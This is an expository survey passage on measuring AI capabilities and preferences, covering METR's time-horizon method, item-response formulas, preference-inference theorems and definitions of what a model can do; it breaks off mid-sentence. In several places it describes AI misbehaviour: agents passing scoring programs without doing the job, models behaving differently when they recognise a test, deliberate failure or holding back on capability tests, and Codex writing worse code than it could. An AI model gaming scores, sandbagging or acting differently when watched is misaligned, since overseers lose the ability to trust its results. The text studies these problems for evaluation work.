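A tester can recover the true score only by assuming that the effect of phrasing averages to zero across the natural ways of asking the question. Most benchmarks phrase each question only one way, so running the same benchmark a thousand times would reduce the random error but not the effect of phrasing. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify such modelling decisions. Disclosure of this kind, like Perrier's, reveals an assumption without testing it. A tester still has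 to reword the questions to find out how large the effect of phrasing is.

### Where more is not always better

All these formulas assume that more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends them to propensities, meaning systematic tendencies such as risk aversion, where too much or too little can cause failure. One of its examples offers $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious chooser takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Only a chooser in between takes the second, which has the highest average.

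Each task therefore has an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success is

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the propensity and a is a slope. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the slope steeper for narrow bands so that success stays near one half at the limits. For the gamble above, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With their adjustments and a basic slope of 1, a chooser at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, and one at 3 about 4 per cent. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the ordinary capability formula returns.

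The researchers tested four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer without knowing the answer. They made the tasks easy, so that failures would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of skill, and pushed models from six families in each direction. The method could measure how far a model's propensity had moved. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone.

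A success rate is less informative about a preference than about a capability, because choosers at −3 and at 1 do equally well on the gamble. The tester needs tasks with different bands to tell them apart. Independence also fails, because a chooser at −1 does better than one at 2 on a band from −3 to 1 but worse on a band from 0 to 4. This rules out deriving the intervals from additive conjoint measurement. They come from a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3, which GPT-4.1 used to assign a band to each task. The formula treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, so an estimated shift of one unit depends on how the rubric spaces its levels.

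## Human working time as a scale of capability

METR measures capability by the time a skilled person needs to do a task. This makes scores easier to interpret because the unit is familiar and comes from outside the tests. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability. If a system has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the system itself works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

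### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

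METR then connects each AI model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the job. Finally, METR fits a curve for each system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted numbers. This is an item response model in which human time supplies the difficulty of each task. At 50 per cent the left side is zero, and at 80 per cent it is ln 4, so the two horizons are

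h₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and h₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

Suppose a system succeeds in 90 per cent of runs on 15-minute tasks, 60 per cent on one-hour tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9, 1.5 and 0.25. Each fourfold increase in time divides the odds by six, so the formula fits exactly. With t in hours, α is ln 1.5, or 0.405, and β is half of ln 6, or 0.896. The 50 per cent horizon is 2^(0.405/0.896) hours, or about 82 minutes, and the 80 per cent horizon is about 28 minutes.

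A model can have a 50 per cent success rate partly because it consistently succeeds on some tasks and consistently fails on others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task will therefore often produce another failure.

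### What a unit of time adds

Time has a true zero, so horizons are on a ratio scale, unlike scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A horizon that goes from one hour to two has doubled, whatever unit of time is used.

Saying that capability doubled when the horizon doubled assumes that capability is proportional to the horizon. If capability is instead the logarithm of the horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of capability, so a move from one hour to two is the same improvement as a move from eight to sixteen. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no good scale of this kind, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it.

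Working time doesn't measure difficulty on a ratio scale, because difficulty doesn't add up the way working times do, or weights on a pan balance. Someone who solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has worked for a thousand hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried.

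If every system's fitted curve has the same β, each doubling of the horizon adds β to the log odds of success on every task, so a doubling is a step of fixed size on the ability scale. In the worked example, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4.

### Rankings at two success rates

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, applied METR's method to an online collection of mathematical problems that people solve partly by programming. They used 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations of AI models on 50 problems. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solution times. The last two columns below come from the fitted curves.

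| System | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) | Success at 30 minutes (%) | Success at 8 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.38 | 1.27 | 94 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.57 | 1.30 | 97 | 9 |

Claude leads at 50 per cent and Gemini leads narrowly at 80 per cent. Gemini's curve is steeper, so the two cross at problems of about 1.4 hours. On these figures, Gemini is the better choice for reliable answers to short problems, and Claude for a chance at long ones. However, Gemini's lead at 80 per cent is far smaller than the uncertainty, since the 90 per cent intervals are 0.72 to 2.55 hours for Claude and 0.97 to 2.17 hours for Gemini.

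If the tester gives every curve the same slope, the 50 per cent horizon is the same multiple of the 80 per cent horizon for every system, so ranking the systems by either horizon gives the same order. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that a common slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Some disagreements between the two rankings on METR's tasks may therefore be noise.

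Employers might care more about a 99 per cent horizon, which METR doesn't report. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and very few could contain errors. If errors made one task in fifty impossible at every length, no system could reach 99 per cent.

### From fifty minutes to sixteen hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

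In January 2026, METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. These are some of the revised 50 per cent horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

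After METR changed its set of tasks, its capability estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but changing the tasks evidently affects extrapolations of the trend.

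The new suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest had estimated times. For the systems at the top of the chart, the human-time scale therefore depended largely on people's estimates of how long the work would take.

Even so, these systems soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When a system solves nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, so its 50 per cent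 point depends on a handful of tasks or lies beyond them.

METR published a new round of evaluations on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. On tasks with checkable answers, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks allow the scale to measure more capable models, but they make it harder to replace estimated times with measured ones, because somebody has to spend weeks doing each task.

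### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, in October 2026, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing log₂ t with a flexible increasing curve f, shared by all the systems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

The fitted curve is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, although the longest takes people 15 times as long as the shortest.

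Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 1 unit for every tenfold increase in time after that. A system then needs to gain 0.2 units of ability to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, and 1 unit to move it from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart would show the two jumps as equal because the horizon grows tenfold each time, even though the second requires five times as large an improvement in ability.

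Nguyen and Fithian tried two versions of their approach, one of which also gives each task its own difficulty and lets related tasks resemble one another. Both predicted held-out results better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those systems' estimates moved outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The re-analysis therefore changes estimates from the GPT-4 period more than recent ones, and it does not challenge the exponential trend.

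The fitted abilities α, rescaled to fit METR's scale, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the re-estimated horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on an interval scale than of the human working time of tasks that systems complete half the time. If so, the minutes are labels on that scale, and they are misleading in the flat stretch.

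Nobody knows whether the curve bends again beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Estimates for long tasks already depend on the choice of formula. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted a simpler model in which a system has a constant chance per hour of making a fatal mistake, so success decays exponentially with human time. For GPT-5.4, the two formulas put the 50 per cent point at 4.07 and 4.28 hours. For a problem that takes people 24 hours, however, the exponential formula gives a success rate below 2 per cent and METR's gives about 11 per cent.

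### Whose working time?

The horizon also depends on whose solving times are used. Holmes and Schmitt recalculated the 50 per cent horizons, in hours, using different numbers of the fastest Project Euler solvers.

| Solvers included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| Fastest 5 | 4.28 | 3.38 | 2.57 |
| Fastest 10 | 7.16 | 4.30 | 4.03 |
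| Fastest 20 | 17.93 | 8.41 | 9.16 |
| Fastest 50 | 107.12 | 37.50 | 44.90 |

The AI systems' answers are the same in every row, yet GPT-5.4's horizon ranges from under three hours to more than four days, and Claude and Gemini switch order. The larger figures are inflated because the site times each solver from when it publishes a problem, and later solvers may have started hours or days afterwards. Holmes and Schmitt chose five solvers for this reason. Their estimate that the longest horizon doubles about every 75 days depends on that choice and is based on only seven models.

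METR times its contractors directly, which avoids the problem of late starts. But in *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on a tiny, biased sample of its peers. METR confirms that most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It adds that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because contractors lack the context professionals have in their own jobs.

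A uniform bias of this kind changes the level of the horizons but not their doubling time. If every recorded time is twice the true time, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be. A bias that grows with task length is more serious because it also changes the doubling time. If recorded time is proportional to true time raised to the power 1.2, for example, the logarithm of the horizon rises 1.2 times as fast as it should, and the estimated doubling time is a sixth too short.

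ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, since someone who gives up would presumably have needed longer. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR's stronger contractors had done the harder tasks, a bias that would grow with task length. These results answer Witkin's objection to the sample fairly well on the growth rate, but they give little reason to trust a particular horizon to the nearest hour.

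### When the horizon becomes infinite

METR defines a system's time horizon using a fixed success rate of 50 or 80 per cent, regardless of how often people succeed. People also fail at long tasks, so a tester could instead define the horizon as the longest task on which a system succeeds at least as often as skilled people do. This horizon can become infinite even if the system improves only gradually.

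Suppose that people's log odds of success on a task of t hours are 1 − 0.3 log₂ t, which gives 73 per cent at one hour and 50 per cent at about ten. Let the system's log odds be 2 − β log₂ t, so that it succeeds 88 per cent of the time at one hour. If β is above 0.3, the system's success falls faster than people's, and people catch up when

log₂ t = 1 / (β − 0.3).

| β | People catch up at | 50% horizon of the system |
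|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 0.4 | 1,024 hours | 32 hours |
| 0.35 | About a million hours | 52.5 hours |
| 0.3 | Never | 102 hours |

In the last row, the system does better than people at every task length, so its human-relative horizon is infinite. It still fails more than half the time on tasks longer than 102 hours.

This matters for forecasts, because a quantity that reaches infinity on some date must eventually outgrow any exponential. Extending a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart would then give too late a date for AI systems to match people on long projects. METR fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. That is evidence against the fixed 50 per cent horizon reaching infinity soon, but it doesn't test the human-relative horizon, which grows much faster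 in the example.

The argument's weakness is that it reaches infinity by extending two straight lines to task lengths at which nobody has tested people or machines. A tiny difference between the slopes determines whether the lines meet at a million hours or never. To estimate that difference, a tester would need success rates for many people on very long tasks.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't involve other people. Witkin thinks this makes the results nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already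 knows the project.

Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The method is unreliable in fields such as video understanding, where METR found little correlation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. If a two-hour task is no harder for AI than a two-minute one, a small error in the fitted curve can move the estimated horizon from minutes to hours.

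In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data on tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's scale is based on the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do a task up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a gap of three- or fourfold.

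The growth rate inside companies also depends on the success rate. We can roughly estimate both horizons from OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours by placing each group at the geometric midpoint of its range and drawing METR's curve through the two points. Between March and October, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 133, while the 80 per cent horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact figures are unreliable because both horizons lie below the midpoint of the shorter range and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. However, they are consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict.

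METR's November evaluations included tasks that no program can score. Its researchers asked AI models to design new evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of the results useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Timing people on such tasks wouldn't solve this, because METR can fit a curve only after someone has decided which attempts succeeded.

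## Separating what an AI wants from what it can do

A test of preferences assumes that the system is competent enough to pick what it prefers, and a test of capability assumes that it wants to succeed. When both assumptions are in doubt, the system's behaviour may not show either what it wants or what it can do. For example, a chess program that loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding.

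### An agent that always goes left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They asked whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe the agent in two parts. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the agent wants it. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in each situation:

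p(R) = π.

An observer sees an agent's policy π and wants to find its reward function R. If a robot turns left at every junction of a maze, at least three pairs of planner and reward function produce this behaviour.

| Description | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes left and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Dislikes left and plans perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
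| Wants nothing and has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |

The habit planner ignores rewards, so its behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The robot might strongly prefer not to turn left but be unable to act on that preference.

Further tests can't decide between these descriptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Suppose a tester leaves a £10 note in the right-hand passage. If the robot still turns left, it may like left more than £10, or it may have a habit that money doesn't affect. If it goes right, it wasn't an always-left robot, but its policy still has three descriptions. It may want the note and plan well, dislike the note and plan perversely, or have a habit of turning towards banknotes. In Savage's theory, the same choices could fit different combinations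 of probability and utility, but here even the sign of the reward is unknown.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. Suppose a helper has to carry it either left or right, and rewards can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the helper goes left when the robot's rewards are −1 for left and 1 for right, the robot gets 2 less than it would have on the right, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 in the worst case, and no other strategy can guarantee less. In general, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the robot's behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

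### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest description doesn't single out the right pair of preferences and planning method.

Suppose the shortest program that sensibly describes a person's wants and failings has 1,000 lines. We can turn it into a description of someone who wants nothing and acts only from habit by adding instructions to work out what the person would do in each situation, make that the habit, and set every reward to zero. If this takes ten more lines, the habit description needs at most 1,010, and there may be a much shorter way to write it. A description that gives the person the opposite wants also takes only a few extra lines. It reverses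 the sign of every reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible description is probably longer than the others. People will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as irrational, and people from different cultures disagree about that. The results about short programs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible description is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion.

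Describing a chess program's play as a habit can look like a trick, because the shortest such description would probably describe the program's search for good moves and call the result a habit. But this is a reason to examine how the program computes its moves, which goes beyond observing its behaviour.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs beliefs that observation alone can't supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

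The most common assumption is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options exponentially more often. This is the softmax rule again, so anyone who uses it to fit utilities to a language model's choices has already assumed a planner. The assumption rules out the perverse robot and implies that the always-left robot likes left. It would also imply that a model that answers "A" nine times in ten, whichever option has that label, likes the letter A. Researchers avoid this conclusion by averaging over both orders of the options. This is sensible, but it assumes that a label isn't the sort of thing a model wants, which the choices don't show.

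Assuming that someone is noisily rational gives wrong answers about their preferences when their mistakes are systematic. For example, somebody who misses the same train every Monday doesn't necessarily want to miss it. Some researchers therefore infer preferences together with a few specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This can work because they have ruled out in advance all other ways of turning preferences into actions.

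Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the conditions under which experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must see its whole environment, choose optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

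Their own experiment shows the difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key first. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. These results could mean that the model gives some value to keys, or that it only wants to reach the goal and has a habit of collecting keys, acquired from descriptions of games in which keys matter.

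### Looking at the design

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a different kind of evidence with an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but in both cases she plans sensibly and makes the same move.

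If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which account is right. The code would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. This only works if the variables are named accurately. In a language model, the variables have no names, so researchers have to work out what the internal activity represents.

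Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read the internal activity of the model controlling their grid agent. From this they recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be reasonable on the model's own map, in which case the error is in its beliefs rather than its goal or planning. But researchers still have to assume that the activity a probe reads is a belief about position.

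### Whose preferences does an agent follow?

When an AI agent makes choices for a user, a tester needs to separate the user's preferences from the agent's own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, does this by assuming a particular planner. In his Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the agent picks option x from a menu S is

P(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S).

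Here u(x) is the strength of the user's preference for x, v(x) is the strength of the AI's own preference for x, and u(S) and v(S) are the sums of these strengths over the menu S. The compliance weight α, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the agent follows the user on a given choice. Alignment is how similar u and v are, and it is separate from α.

The following numbers come from Suleymanov's example, with lunches in place of his abstract options. They are the probabilities of each choice.

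| Chooser and menu | Soup | Salad | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, all three | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| AI, all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| User, soup or salad | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |
| AI, soup or salad | 7/15 | 8/15 | – |

The user's odds of choosing soup over salad are 3 to 2 on both menus, as Luce's rule requires. The AI's odds are even on the full menu but 7 to 8 on the short one. No single set of strengths could produce that shift, but a mixture of two sets can.

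Write A for the AI's probabilities and H for the human user's, with 3 for the full menu and 2 for the short one. Two quantities give the compliance weight:

Δ = A₃(soup) · A₂(salad) − A₃(salad) · A₂(soup),

Φ = A₃(soup) · H₂(salad) − A₃(salad) · H₂(soup) + H₃(soup) · A₂(salad) − H₃(salad) · A₂(soup).

Δ measures how much the AI's own odds shift between menus. Φ measures the mismatch when we use the AI's odds on one menu to predict the user's on the other, and the reverse. Under the model, α = Δ/Φ = (1/45)/(2/45) = 1/2. On the full menu, subtracting half of each of the user's probabilities from the AI's leaves 1/12 for soup, 1/6 for salad and 1/4 for pizza. Dividing these by 1 − α, also one half, gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the AI's choice probabilities if it followed only its own preferences. The AI's own strengths are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, while the user's are 3 : 2 : 1.

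What a tester can recover depends on the data.

| Data | Pattern | What the choices identify |
|---|---|---|
| AI and user | Their choices differ | α, and u and v up to a multiple |
| AI and user | Their choices are identical | Only u |
| AI only, at least four options | The AI's odds shift between menus | α, u and v, but not which preferences are the user's |
| AI only | The AI's odds never shift | Neither α nor how similar u and v are |

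In the second row, an agent that shares the user's preferences looks the same as one that has different preferences but always defers. If the two agents later became slightly less compliant, only the one with different preferences would start making choices the user dislikes. In the third row, swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every probability unchanged, so a weight of 0.75 can't be distinguished from one of 0.25. The result also allows for rare coincidences in which identification fails.

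A model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it, so the preferences and capabilities measured in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. To detect this, Suleymanov suggests comparing the model's compliance weight in a monitored laboratory with its weight in the field. The comparison is harder because weights of 0.75 and 0.25 can be confused, unless the tester can identify the user's preferences from some other source.

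The Luce Alignment Model's weakness is that a language model's odds can shift for reasons other than a second set of preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, adding a portfolio that no sensible investor would choose changed the odds between two others. Under the Luce Alignment Model, such a shift would count as evidence of a second set of preferences. The tester can check for this because, if the model is right, every pair of options whose odds shift must give the same α. In the example, salad and pizza also give one half. But the check needs a lot of data. Just establishing at two standard errors that the AI's odds of soup against salad had shifted would take about 2,250 choices from each menu.

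Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to the formula. An AI with reversed preferences that picked options in inverse proportion to how much it liked them would make the same choices. The tester can therefore recover v only by assuming that the AI tends to choose what it likes.

### When a failure doesn't show inability

A model can do poorly on a capability test because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Models wrote worse essays when the prize would go to a harmful cause than when no prize was stated. A definition of capability therefore has to say whether failures from lack of effort count as a lack of capability.

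*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives two sufficient conditions for a model to be capable of a task. One is that somebody can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on far less data than it was first trained on, altering its internals, or using some other technique that draws on latent abilities instead of adding new ones. The other is that the model is capable of another task that requires this one. For example, a model that can do long multiplication can also add.

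The researchers used this definition to identify a kind of misalignment with the user's intent, in which a model produces one output when the user would prefer another, although it can produce the preferred output and can distinguish cases where the user wants one from cases where the user wants the other. They wrote solutions containing subtle bugs for 30 programming problems, then placed three examples, either correct or buggy, before each new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

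When its prompt contained buggy examples, Codex therefore wrote worse code than it could. The paper describes it as trying to continue the text in its prompt rather than help the user. The researchers think it unlikely that the unusual prompts confused the model, because its training data contained plenty of bad code. Their diagnosis also requires that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. This claim rests on the assumption that a little training would teach it to recognise the instruction.

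The definition has a gap because it is hard to tell whether extra training draws out an ability or creates one. If a model can translate Estonian after training on 500 examples, it may have already known most of the language, or it may have learned much of it from the examples. The number of examples is evidence of which happened, but no particular number marks the boundary.

### What a model would do if it tried

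Harding and Sharadin proposed a different account in 2024, adapted from a philosophical analysis of human ability. On their account, a model can do something if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at doing that thing. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience and don't suppose that the model has intentions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use two parts of Harding and Sharadin's account in a scheme for describing tests. Under this scheme, a tester should state which model the claim is about and the test conditions, such as the temperature setting, the tools and the computing budget.

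A tester can check whether a model is trying by changing the question in two ways. Suppose the task is to say which of two dates is earlier. Changing the dates so that the other one is earlier should change the answer, while rewording the question should not. The tester discards answers that fail these checks and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a model answers 54 of 100 questions correctly, and 60 of its answers pass the checks, including all 54 correct ones, its success rate rises from 54 to 90 per cent. The result is less convincing when few answers remain, because a model that attempted only the five easiest questions could score 100 per cent.

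The two definitions disagree about some cases.

| Case | Codex definition | Harding and Sharadin |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but does the task well when reworded | Capable | Capable |
| Succeeds only after brief extra training | Capable, if the training drew out a latent ability | The retrained model is a new model, so this is indirect evidence |
| Has memorised the answers to the test | Capable, if right answers are enough | Not shown, since it may fail on new questions |
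| Training has made it never attempt the task | Capable, if some technique still gets it to do the task | Unclear, since there are no attempts to score |

The check for trying doesn't detect a model that gets answers wrong on purpose. If a model always names the later date when asked for the earlier one, its answers change when the order of the dates changes and stay the same when the wording does. The check therefore counts every answer as an attempt, and the model scores zero. A tester would notice, because a model that was guessing would get some two-option questions right, so one that gets them all wrong must know which date is earlier. This is the same problem as the perverse planner, and the fuller definition can handle it because "giving the wrong answer" explains the outputs better than "giving the right answer". On open-ended tasks, deliberate failure is much harder to tell from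 ordinary failure.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative definition, under which a model is capable of addition if any circuit inside it can add, whether or not the circuit is ever active. A model that never attempts the task can therefore still be capable of it, but testers would have to find the circuit to show it.

### How many failures are enough?

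The simplest way to find out whether a model can do something is often to ask it to do it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) studied three models that generally avoided non-causal solutions, such as supernatural ones, in stories and problem-solving. When the researchers explicitly asked for such content, the models produced it in 80 to 87 per cent of trials. These trials were added after the main study, with only 30 per model, so they show that the models have the ability but provide little evidence of how reliable it is.

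Testers can also repeat the same question. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of success in one attempt, from capability, which requires only that correct answers are among those the model can realistically produce. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But on a question with four possible answers, random guessing has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a single success over many attempts is little evidence of capability when guessing is easy.

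*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sets two thresholds. A task is feasible for a model only if the model's success rate is high enough to rule out lucky guesses, and it is out of reach if the rate is close to zero. Even after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 100 further attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success, which matters if the task is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the model was trying. If it was holding back, the 128 failures are almost no evidence of what it could do.

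A single pass rate can hide the difference between tasks that a model can't do and tasks that it does only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates them with a floor, the share of tasks that a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share that it solves at least once. Suppose two models each make four attempts at ten tasks, and both succeed in 60 per cent of attempts. One solves six tasks every time and never solves the others, so its floor and ceiling are both 60 per cent. The other solves nine tasks at least once but none every time, so its floor is 0 and its ceiling is 90 per cent. The second model can solve more tasks than the first, but it solves none of them reliably.

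### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure trying itself. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure a model's skill on the parts of a task, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compare the prediction with its actual result:

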